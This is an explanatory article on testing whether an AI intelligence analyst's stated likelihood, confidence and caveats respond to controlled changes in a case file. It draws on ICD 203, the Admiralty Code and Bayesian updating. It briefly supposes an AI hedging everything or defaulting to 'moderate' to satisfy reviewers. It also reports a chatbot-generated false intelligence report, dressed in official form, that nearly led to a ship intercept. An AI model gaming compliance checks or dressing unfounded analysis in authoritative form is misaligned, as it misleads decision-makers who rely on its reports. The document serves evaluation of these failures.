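# Testing whether an AI analyst's confidence levels and caveats respond to changes in the evidence

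## Confidence levels, source grades and caveats in intelligence reports

An intelligence assessment is a written judgment about something its readers cannot easily check, such as whether a government is building a weapon or whether an army will cross a border. The evidence is usually incomplete and some of it may be false, so analysts state how probable the event is (its likelihood) and how well founded the judgment is (their analytic confidence). They also add caveats, which state limits on the evidence, the assumptions or the reasoning. A commander with no time to read the underlying reports relies on these statements to decide how much to trust the judgment.

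Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now write intelligence reports, including phrases like "we have moderate confidence" in the expected places. It is hard to tell from a single document whether such a phrase depends on the evidence. An AI analyst is a language model, or a system built on one, that reads reporting and writes an assessment. A counterfactual sensitivity test gives the analyst matched versions of one case file (the set of reports on a question) that differ only in one deliberate change to the evidence. The tester then checks whether the stated confidence and the caveats change as that difference warrants.

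Deciding how a difference in the evidence should affect confidence levels and caveats requires a standard of good practice. The most detailed public standard is American, and human analysts have struggled with parts of it for years.

### What Directive 203 requires

The standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues for all the US intelligence agencies it oversees. James Clapper, then the director, signed the present version on 2 January 2015 to replace one from June 2007. ODNI has since made at least two technical amendments, neither of which concerns the rules on uncertainty. The first carries out a memorandum of August 2022 and concerns the ombuds, an official who handles complaints about biased or politicized analysis. The second requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive annual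 training in the standards.

Agencies still judge their work by these standards. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 intelligence products. It said they fell short of CIA and community-wide tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations.

Several of the directive's nine "tradecraft standards" bear on confidence and caveats. Under the first, analysts should identify the sources behind a judgment and describe whatever affects their quality, including the age of the information, the source's access, any motive or leaning that might bias the account, and possible deception. The directive strongly encourages analysts to summarize the strengths and weaknesses of the whole source base and indicate which sources matter most to the key judgments.

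The second standard covers uncertainty. Analysts should state how likely the event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. They should also explain what causes the uncertainty, such as gaps in knowledge or the age and amount of the information, and how much the judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should name indicators that would raise or lower the uncertainty. This last requirement resembles a sensitivity test, except that the human analyst states in advance what new evidence would change the judgment, while a tester changes the evidence and checks whether the judgment changes.

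For likelihood, the directive has a fixed vocabulary. Analysts choose one of two sets of terms, and ODNI strongly discourages mixing them.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
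| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The bands differ considerably in width. An estimate can rise from 56% to 79% and remain "likely", while a change from 54% to 56% changes the word. A reader who compares only the wording of two assessments can therefore miss a large shift or make too much of a tiny one.

The directive also says that analysts should distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments, and should acknowledge significant contrary reporting. When a judgment differs from an earlier one, they should explain what new information or reasoning led to the change, without using "boilerplate language". They should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. This last rule is useful when the analyst is an AI, which could otherwise easily satisfy a reviewer who only looks for hedges by hedging everything.

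### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Suppose an assessment contains these two sentences: "Country A is unlikely to test a missile this month. We have high confidence in this judgment." The first sentence means the chance of a test is between 20% and 45%, and the second describes how strong the grounds for that estimate are. The analyst might have high confidence because several well-placed informants, reporting independently, describe a leadership that leans against a test but has not ruled one out. Another analyst whose only evidence is a second-hand rumor to the same effect might also write "unlikely", but would have to add "low confidence". Both analysts give a test the same chance, but the second should be much quicker to abandon the estimate when a contrary report arrives.

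Readers easily mistake "high confidence" for "very likely", which here would reverse the meaning. To prevent this, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

Likelihood and confidence are still connected. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence officers, examined the use of confidence levels in a paper that ODNI released in 2024 and that covers information up to April 2019. In their invented examples, it is plausible to judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia, but nonsensical to judge with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade. Near-certainty needs strong evidence, and low confidence means the evidence is weak. So when someone weakens the evidence in a case file, it may be right for both measures to change, and an AI analyst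 that lowers its confidence to "low" but keeps "almost certainly" has responded only partly.

The university's main criticism is that agencies judge confidence by different criteria. The 2007 directive required analysts to indicate a level of confidence and explain the basis for it, but didn't define the levels. Most agencies adopted low, moderate and high from the National Intelligence Council, which produces the community's joint estimates, but they disagreed about the criteria. All put the quality of the sourcing first, and some also weighed the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. One agency could therefore assign "high" confidence and another "moderate" on the same file without either making a mistake.

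In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the source material, but it discontinued the pilot. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, the flawed analysis that preceded the 2003 war, contained confidence language that it did not explain. In response, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring reviewers to evaluate, among other things, whether intelligence products "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The 2007 directive put that law into practice. Senior readers still complained that they could not tell what the levels meant, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance that separated statements of probability from statements of confidence. The 2015 directive adopted this separation.

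According to the university's researchers, the change did not end the confusion, and agencies were still writing new guidance notes in December 2018. The 2015 directive supports their main point. It lists what confidence may be based on, including the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but gives no criterion for telling low confidence from moderate or moderate from high. The researchers set out four options (better guidance, a more rigorous construct, a replacement or no change) and asked their readers to choose. Their evidence on agency practice is now more than seven years old, and practice may have improved since.

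When confidence levels are undefined, it is hard to grade the level an AI analyst chooses. A model that writes "moderate" where the tester expected "low" may be applying another agency's criteria, so a tester who wants to grade the level itself probably has to define the levels in the model's instructions. The direction of a change is easier to judge. Every agency in the university's survey put the quality of the sourcing first, so confidence should not rise if the key source in a file goes from proven to doubtful and nothing else changes.

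The researchers also noticed that most products seemed to use "moderate" by default. A writer who always chooses "moderate" complies with the format and will rarely look foolish, but the reader learns nothing from the word.

### The Admiralty Code

Confidence in an assessment depends partly on the reports behind it, and many services grade each report. Directive 203 instead requires analysts to describe sources in words, following its companion, Directive 206. The best-known grading system is the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence devised around the start of the Second World War. NATO forces use a closely related version. Each grade has a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information, though the wording varies a little between manuals.

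| Grade | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about the source's trustworthiness or competence; a record of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts; valid information most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubts; valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubts; valid information on some past occasions |
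| E | Unreliable | A record of invalid information |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No basis for an evaluation |
| 1 | Confirmed | Independent sources confirm it; logical and consistent with other information |
| 2 | Probably true | No confirmation, but logical and consistent with other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | No confirmation; reasonably logical and in agreement with some other information |
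| 4 | Doubtful | No confirmation; possible but not logical, with no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Illogical, and other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for an evaluation |

A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. The letter and the number are meant to be independent, although human graders tend to let one influence the other. For example, a report is graded A5 if a source with an excellent record passes on a rumor that everything else contradicts, and E1 if a known fabricator reports something that others confirm.

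F and 6 lie outside the scale that the other grades form. An informant nobody has dealt with before gets an F, and may turn out to be excellent. An informant who has repeatedly invented stories gets an E. Changing a grade from B to E should normally lower confidence in the report more than changing it from B to F, because the E is evidence against the source, while the F only removes what the reader knew about it. Anyone who reads the letters as American school marks, with F for "fail", will wrongly treat F as worse than E. A language model may make this mistake because it has seen many school marks in its training data.

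The number 1 in a grade such as B1 already includes corroboration, meaning support from a further source whose information has an independent origin. If a tester deletes the corroborating report from a case file but leaves the remaining one at B1, the file contradicts itself and the right response is no longer clear.

### Caveats and boilerplate caveats

Here are two caveats that might follow the same judgment about a shipment of weapons:

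- "This judgment rests on one informant, who heard about the shipment second-hand."
- "Our information is incomplete, and further reporting could change this assessment."

The first caveat gives the reader a reason for doubt specific to this case. The second is typical boilerplate, which appears whether or not the evidence gives a reason for it. It is true of practically every assessment, and an analyst could add it even to a judgment supported by ten eyewitnesses.

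That definition depends on when a caveat appears, so the wording alone cannot show whether a caveat is boilerplate. If a tester adds two independent eyewitness reports to the file and the AI analyst still writes that the judgment rests on one second-hand informant, the caveat is boilerplate despite its detail, and it is now false as well. A vague sentence about incomplete information, however, carries some information if the model writes it only when the file is thin, though a reader with a single assessment would have no way of knowing that.

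A reviewer who checks one assessment at a time against the directive can confirm that it has a likelihood term, a confidence level in a separate sentence and an explanation of the uncertainty, and can compare that explanation with the sources. But the reviewer cannot tell from a single assessment what the writer would have written if the sources had been better or worse.

### AI in the drafting of assessments

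The CIA has begun to use AI for this work. In a speech on April 9, 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, but analysts would still do the thinking (Defense One, 2026). Ellis expected the agency to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade. According to GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), CIA officers would stay in the process, though Ellis also disclosed that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes that report as the work of AI with no human involvement, and reports that AI coworkers will be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within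 two years.

One item on Ellis's list could let a stock caveat through if AI both helps to draft the key judgments and compares the draft with the standards. A stock caveat is the sort of sentence that would satisfy a compliance check.

In September 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, revealed an incident from that spring, during the war with Iran. A report had circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

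According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarizes CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent it out. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that this format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. He also relays CNN's finding that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

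The story rests on one news organization and four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. If the story is accurate, the original error was a misreading of evidence, which a test of confidence levels would not have corrected. The second stage is more relevant here. Readers had learned to trust this kind of document because people who write one have usually done the work its form implies. AI supplied the form without that work, after the mistake had been made, and the operation got as far as it did before anyone rechecked the evidence.

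The US Air Force has published the general problem as an open research question. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of the 55th Wing, a reconnaissance unit, ask how anyone can verify that language models comply with Directive 203 when they do intelligence work. The staff are concerned with systems that retrieve documents from a database and then write from them, which they consider too useful to ignore for summarizing what the agencies know. They single out objectivity, independence from political considerations and traceability to the underlying sources. They don't list the explanation of uncertainty, but traceability is closely related to it, since a confidence level that does not depend on the sources can hardly be traced to them.

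They worry, among other things, that a model may invent its sources and that identical inputs can produce different outputs. The second problem complicates any comparison between two assessments. If an AI analyst reports high confidence on one version of a case file and moderate confidence on another, the edit may have caused the difference, or the model might have varied between the two levels even if the file hadn't changed.

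## Building matched versions of a case file

A tester runs each version of the file many times and compares the averages to separate the effect of an edit from the model's ordinary variation. The test needs several other precautions because details that should not matter, such as which of two reports comes last, also affect a language model's answers.

Researchers who test language models had worked out the basic method by 2020. That year, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a testing method that includes directional tests, in which the tester edits an input in a way that should push the output one way and checks that it does not go the other. For instance, adding an insult to a customer's message should not make a model rate the message as friendlier. CheckList also includes invariance tests, in which an edit such as changing a name should not affect the output. In the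 same year, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, for which experts alter existing test questions slightly, usually just enough to change the correct answer. A confidence level rarely has a single correct value, so the test of an AI analyst mostly uses directional tests.

### The weapons-plant file

A fictional plant at Tarsk made artillery shells until an explosion closed it two years ago. The AI analyst has to judge whether the plant will restart within six months.

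The question has a deadline and a definite outcome, and the model cannot have learned the answer in training because the plant does not exist. A good question also leaves room for the estimate to rise or fall. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, were asked simply for a percentage. They gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. A model that already writes "98%" has little room to raise its estimate when a second source is added. Running the base file first makes it possible to adjust the background until the estimates fall perhaps between 40% and 70%.

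The background in the Tarsk file includes evidence for and against a restart. Satellite photographs show guards and a freshly cleared access road, but no heat from the boilers. In a newspaper interview, the defense minister promised more shells but didn't name a plant. The most important item is a report from a ministry official, who says the plant's manager has orders to recall the workforce and restart the line within four months. The four basic versions differ only in the reports that accompany this background.

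| Version | Main report | Additional report |
|---|---|---|
| One good source | Official with grade B; 7 of 8 earlier reports proved correct | Unrelated report on road repairs |
| One poor source | The same words from an official with grade D; 4 of 8 earlier reports proved correct | Unrelated report on road repairs |
| Two independent sources | As with one good source | A rail manager with grade B, who read the order himself, also reports it |
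| Two reports with a shared origin | As with one good source | The same rail manager, who heard of the order from the official, also reports it |

The records of seven and four correct reports out of eight come from *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026). They built 500 fictional scenarios and sent 48 separate requests about each one to 13 models. The models chose between conflicting accounts instead of writing assessments, but the method of building the scenarios also suits tests of written assessments.

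The Tarsk file includes each source's reliability letter from the Admiralty Code but leaves out the credibility number, because a model could raise its confidence based on a 1 alone rather than on where the two reports came from.

### Changing one feature and nothing else

The tester changes one letter and one digit between the good-source and poor-source versions. The independent-source and shared-origin versions differ only in a clause about how the rail manager learned of the order. Because the edits are so small, any consistent difference in the output probably comes from the feature being tested. Each edit must still leave the file consistent. If a covering note describes the official as "our best source in the ministry", the tester has to change that too.

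Adding a report also makes a file longer, and a model might become more confident simply because it has more to read. The one-source versions therefore include a report on road repairs that is about as long as the rail manager's.

The order of reports in a case file can also affect which one a model accepts. Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of two conflicting reports while keeping their contents and the times of the events fixed. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, chose whichever report came last more often, and the swap changed the share of its choices for one account by 44 percentage points. InternVL3.5-14B chose whichever came first more often, with a change of 39 points. The swap had almost no effect on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, but it had a 14-point effect on GPT-5.4. A tester should keep the order the same within each comparison, then repeat the comparison with the reports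 reversed to check whether the result depends on their order.

A template with one slot for the changed detail prevents unintended differences in wording between versions and takes little extra work. Having a language model write each version from scratch is quick and produces natural prose, but the new wording may have its own effect. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open models correct answers to trivia questions and asked how probable it was that each answer was right. Replacing one accepted form of an answer with the dataset's standard form raised stated confidence by 11 points on average. Across all four of their datasets, replacing another model's plausible wrong answer with the right one raised it by only about 6 points. Trivia answers are much shorter than intelligence reports, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

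### Placebo edits

Even a careful edit may change a model's answer simply because the text is different. To measure this effect, the tester makes a placebo edit, a change of similar size that should not affect the judgment, such as giving the newspaper a different name or replacing the road repairs with a school renovation. The tester has to choose the placebo carefully. Changing the time of the satellite photographs from nine in the morning to ten is a placebo, but dating them a year earlier isn't, because old photographs are worse evidence about the next six months.

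Zhang and colleagues tested whether adding a tidy record of the evidence, arranged by source, would make models less sensitive to the order of the reports. As a placebo, they instead added irrelevant material of about the same length. In Qwen3.5-27B, the order effect was 41.8 points with the original text, 16.0 with the irrelevant material and about 2 with the tidy record. So roughly two-thirds of the apparent benefit came from adding text of any kind, and without the placebo the researchers would have credited all of it to the record. A second model of the same size, Qwen3.6-27B, showed a similar pattern, but in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B the irrelevant material made the order effect larger. These reactions would have been hard to predict from the content of the added text.

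It is better to use several placebo edits than one, because a single edit could happen to have an unusually large or small effect. The spread of their results shows how much the analyst's output varies when nothing relevant has changed, and an edit that matters should produce a shift clearly outside that range.

### Asking for likelihood and confidence in the same way

Each run should end with the same three items in the same format: a likelihood as a percentage, with the matching term from Directive 203; an analytic confidence of low, moderate or high, as defined in the instructions; and the full assessment. The tester keeps the whole text to score its caveats later by a separate method.

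Most research on "confidence" in language models concerns the probability that the model's own answer is correct. For a yes-or-no question such as the one about Tarsk, that probability corresponds to likelihood, not to analytic confidence in the directive's sense. The experiments below provide little direct evidence about how a model chooses between "low" and "moderate", but they show that the number a model gives depends partly on how someone asks for it.

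The choice of scale can affect the confidence levels a model reports. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models factual and mathematical questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. When the bottom of the scale was raised to 60, the models' ratings crowded closer to the top instead of spreading over the new range. For every model, ratings from 0 to 20 distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than ratings from 0 to 100.

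When an AI analyst favors numbers like these, a modest change in the evidence may leave the number in a single reply unchanged or move it suddenly from 90 to 95, so averages over many runs are more informative. The advantage of the 0–20 scale probably isn't large enough to justify giving up percentages for likelihood, since the directive defines its terms in percentages. Whichever scale the tester chooses, every version needs to use the same one.

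*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports, based on 30 experimental conditions, that stated confidence depends on the format of the request. It recommends against using stated confidence alone to decide which answers to act on.

Kim and Kang found that the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer can be an even more fragile measure than the confidence it states in writing, so a tester with access to these probabilities can't rely on them to avoid the problem. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it. The average probability of the answer's tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Most of the effect came from the instruction. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and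 dataset, the change reversed which was better calibrated, stated confidence or token probability, meaning which was closer to the actual rate of correct answers.

Other experiments are more reassuring about small changes of wording. In *Look It Up* (2025), two equivalent requests for a confidence score gave results that correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 on 100 questions for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. However, a correlation can miss a constant difference. If one wording raised every score by exactly ten points, the correlation would be perfect, but a tester who used that wording for only one version of a file would find a ten-point shift unrelated to the evidence.

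In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tried ten phrasings of the instruction on 11 models. On two of their question sets, stated confidence typically varied by only one or two points out of 100. The rewordings they describe are slight ("answer the question" against "provide an answer to the question"), so a new scale or format could still have larger effects.

A confidence score can also be steady because it never responds to anything. Xia and colleagues checked for this by having each model answer the same question ten times, grouping the answers by meaning and comparing their confidence scores. They measured sensitivity as how much more confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For stated confidence, it was only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models gave almost the same confidence to contradictory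 answers, at least one of which had to be wrong.

They also ran a simulation that shows why a good calibration score cannot replace matched versions. An artificial confidence score based only on the difficulty of each question, not the answer, was almost perfectly calibrated and ranked right answers above wrong ones 83% of the time, but its sensitivity was zero. Similarly, an AI analyst that had learned that closed factories restart about a third of the time might be well calibrated over a hundred such case files without using the reports in any of them.

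A tester can use a check from *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) to see how much the wording of the request affects a particular model's stated confidence. The tester keeps the question and answer fixed and asks for the confidence again with two equivalent prompts. Any difference must then come from the wording or from random variation.

### A fresh context for every run

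Changing the evidence partway through a conversation saves time, but it doesn't measure what the test is meant to measure. An example is giving the analyst one version, reading its assessment, and then writing, "Now suppose the source is unreliable."

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested the effect of showing a model its earlier answer. They asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. In a follow-up prompt, they either displayed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx", and added advice from another model. Because the adviser was fictitious, the researchers could choose whether it agreed, disagreed or offered nothing, and what accuracy to claim for it. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the two options, not from a stated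 number.

The study's main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. When the first answer was shown and no advice was given, the model never changed its answer. Showing the first answer also raised the model's confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it added no new information about the city.

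Contradictory advice had the opposite effect. Kumaran and colleagues calculated how much an ideal reasoner would revise its confidence, given its initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma revised its confidence 2.58 times as much as the ideal reasoner would when the advice disagreed, and about 1.1 times as much when it agreed. The larger Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also showed both tendencies.

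When a model sees both versions of a case file in the same conversation, it may cling to its first assessment and also overreact to anything that contradicts it. These tendencies shift its answers in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. If the likelihood for Tarsk falls by 15 points after the tester comments on the source, the fall could reflect the source's record, the fact that the comment reads as criticism, or both.

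A model's tendency to stick to what it said earlier may also affect the confidence it states. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that a model was more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

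Each run should start in a new context, with no trace of any other version of the case file. If the AI analyst keeps notes or memories between sessions, the tester has to clear them. A separate test of how an analyst revises an assessment as reports arrive would be useful, because real analysts do that constantly, but it couldn't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the earlier assessment.

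### Ladders and factorial designs

A single pair of versions shows whether confidence responds to a feature, but it can badly misrepresent how. Kumaran and colleagues varied the adviser's claimed accuracy from 50% to 100% in steps of ten, which revealed a pattern that two levels would have missed. When the adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, Gemma nearly always switched if its initial confidence was below a certain level and rarely switched if it was above, rather than becoming gradually more willing to switch as confidence fell.

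An ideal reasoner facing two options should switch when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. If the adviser is right 60% of the time, that means switching only when initial confidence is below 60%. Gemma's actual thresholds were far higher:

| Adviser's claimed accuracy | Ideal threshold for switching | Gemma's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

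Gemma usually gave up an answer it held with 70% confidence when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, even though it had been told in the prompt that such an adviser is no better than a coin toss.

For Tarsk, a ladder might give the official four, five, six, seven or eight correct reports out of eight and change nothing else. The analyst's estimate of the likelihood of a restart should rise as the record improves, or at least never fall. If the analyst has a threshold between six and seven, a tester who compared only seven with eight would conclude that it ignores the source's record, and one who compared only six with seven would think it very sensitive to that record. It helps to include a rung where the evidence is uninformative, as the coin-toss adviser's was, because a shift there shows that the model is reacting to the mere presence of a report.

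The effect of one feature may depend on another. A second independent source, for example, might matter a great deal if the official's record is poor and hardly at all if it is excellent. To find out, the tester uses a factorial design, which includes every combination of the features. Two features, such as a good or poor record and the presence or absence of independent support, require four versions. Zhang and colleagues used eight versions because they varied three features at two levels each: the source's record, the quality of the current evidence and the independence of the reports.

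Every additional two-level feature doubles the number of versions, and the combined effects may be small. A pilot for Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggested a large interaction between the quality and the independence of the evidence. When they tested for it again with six Qwen models on 300 scenarios, they could estimate the interaction for five of the models and found it in none of them. It is probably better to start with ladders for single features and use a factorial design only when there is a specific reason to expect an interaction.

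### Recognition and influence

Suppose the analyst gives Tarsk the same 60% chance of restarting whether the official's record is good or poor. It may have overlooked the record, or it may be able to say which official is more reliable but not use that information in its estimate. These faults need different remedies, so the tester also asks directly about the feature that was changed, such as how many of the official's earlier reports proved correct or whether the rail manager learned of the order independently.

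Zhang and colleagues found that a model can recognize which of two sources has the better record without this affecting which account it chooses. Qwen3.8-27B identified that source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two sources' records had no effect on its choice. GPT-6 Sol was equally good at identifying the better source, and the same swap reversed its choice every time.

They asked these questions in separate contexts from the judgments because a question about the official's record draws attention to it, which alone could change the assessment that follows. When they restated the relevant facts in plain prose before asking Qwen3.5-27B for its choice, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 point to almost 26. Nobody tells an analyst at work which detail matters, so pointing it out first in a test would overstate how well the analyst performs.

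### Comparing the runs

The number of runs needed depends on how much the output varies. If the stated likelihood for each version has a standard deviation of *s* points from run to run, and the tester runs each version *n* times, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is *s*√(2/*n*). With a standard deviation of 10 points and 50 runs per version, the standard error is 2 points and the 95% margin of error is about ±4 points. With 5 runs per version, the margin is about ±12 points, so the test can detect only a large shift.

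This assumes that the runs vary. Most models have a temperature setting, which controls how randomly they choose each token. At zero, a model gives nearly the same reply every time, so the tester learns little more from fifty runs than from one. The tester should normally use whatever setting the analyst will have in practice. If that is zero, the variation has to come from several placebo versions instead.

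Suppose the AI analyst's average estimate of the likelihood of a restart is 64% for the good-source version, 61% after a placebo edit and 48% for the poor-source version. The estimate drops 16 points from the good-source version to the poor-source version, but 3 of those points could come from editing the text, whatever the edit says. Comparing the poor-source version with the placebo gives a better estimate of the source's effect, 13 points. Whether 13 points is enough depends on how much the official's record should matter, which takes some probability theory to work out.

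Analytic confidence has no natural units, so it is safer to count how often the analyst chooses each level than to average the levels. A tester might report that the analyst chose "high" in 30 of 50 runs with the good source and in 8 of 50 with the poor one. Converting the levels to 1, 2 and 3 and averaging them makes sense only if the step from low to moderate is as large as the step from moderate to high, and nothing in the directive supports that.

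Agreement between runs is also worth recording. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, the share of repeated answers that agreed was about twice as good as stated confidence at ranking answers by how likely they were to be right, but took roughly ten times as much computation. Agreement can't replace an estimate of likelihood, though, because fifty runs can all produce the answer that the plant will "probably" restart, and the evidence may support an estimate of just 60%.

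The tester should also count failed runs. The smallest model that Zhang and colleagues tested gave a valid reply to only 21% of requests, too few to estimate how it responded to the evidence. Even rare failures can distort the results. If the analyst declines to give a likelihood in a fifth of the poor-source runs and in none of the others, dropping those runs would hide some of its response to the weaker source.

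All of these figures describe one file about one plant. Fifty more runs on Tarsk would make them more precise, but the tester needs more files to learn how the analyst handles a question about a coup or a missile test. Zhang and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole scenarios when they calculated their margins of error, since 48 requests about the same scenario are not 48 independent pieces of evidence about a model.

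## How far stated confidence should move

In the Tarsk example, the AI analyst's estimate was 13 points lower when the official's record was poor than when it was good. A tester can calculate how large the difference should have been by assigning a few numbers to the sources.

### Bayes' rule and the Tarsk file

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which divide the chance that a claim is true by the chance that it is false. A probability of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. When a report arrives, a rational reader updates these odds as follows:

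new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which uses updating by this ratio as its benchmark, points out that independent pieces of evidence should lead to the same final probability whether they arrive one by one or all at once. So an analyst whose final estimate depends on the order of two such reports has made a mistake.

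Suppose the satellite photographs, the minister's interview and the rest of the background give a prior probability of 30% that a restart is coming. Suppose the official with the good record would report a restart in 80% of the cases where one was coming and 20% of the cases where none was. The likelihood ratio is then 80/20, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.43 by 4 gives odds of 1.71, which is a probability of 63%. If the figures for the official with the poor record are 55% and 45%, the ratio is only 1.22, and the probability rises to 34%.

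A source with a high hit rate is still weak evidence if it also often reports events that never happen. An official might report a restart in 80% of cases where one happens but also in 60% of cases where none does, perhaps because the ministry likes good news. The likelihood ratio is then 1.33, so the official's report would raise the estimate only to 0.36.

If the rail manager is as accurate as the good official and reports the order independently, the odds quadruple again and the probability reaches 0.87. But if the rail manager only repeats the official's account, the second report would arrive whether or not the plant was restarting, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.63. An analyst that counts the repetition as new evidence will answer 0.87, which is 24 points too high. Intelligence services have made this mistake with real informants.

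| Version | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a restart | Term in Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | none | 0.30 | unlikely |
| One poor source | 1.22 | 0.34 | unlikely |
| One good source | 4 | 0.63 | likely |
| Two reports with a shared origin | 4 × 1 | 0.63 | likely |
| Two independent sources | 4 × 4 | 0.87 | very likely |

The figure of 0.87 is an upper limit, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the two sources' errors about the restart are independent. But the official and the rail manager both rely on the same order. If the ministry issued it to deceive foreign intelligence, or cancels it next month, both will be wrong. For the file as written, the right answer probably lies between 0.63 and 0.87. A tester who wants it closer to 0.87 could give the rail manager separate evidence, such as bookings for steel deliveries to the plant.

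### Measuring the shift in odds

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing shifts, because the same report moves different priors by different amounts. The good source raises an estimate of 30% by 33 points, to 63%, but raises one of 60% by only 26 points, to 86%. In both cases the odds quadruple. Researchers often measure shifts in the logarithm of the odds, because the expected shift then equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, whatever the prior. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, used this measure to separate the effect of evidence from the model's prior.

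The same method works for the 13-point difference. After the placebo edit, the analyst's estimate was 61% with the good source (odds of 1.56) and 48% with the poor source (odds of 0.92). The official's record therefore changed the odds by a factor of 1.7, while the assumed ratios of 4 and 1.22 imply a factor of 3.3. On the logarithmic scale, the analyst moved a little less than half as far as it should have. Its response would be correct if the official with the poor record were still right about 70% of the time, which is hard to believe of someone who was right four times out of eight.

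A stated probability of 0% or 100% has infinite log odds, so a single such reply would make an average unusable. The tester can treat these replies as 1% and 99%, the ends of the directive's scale.

### The strength and the weight of evidence

The two officials report the order in the same words, and only their records differ. In the terms that the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky used in 1992, the officials' reports have the same strength but different weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, such as the warmth of a letter of recommendation. Weight is how much trust it deserves, which depends on factors such as the letter writer's credibility or the size of a sample. Griffin and Tversky argued that people focus on strength and pay too little attention to weight, so they are overconfident when strong evidence carries little weight and underconfident when weak evidence carries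 a lot.

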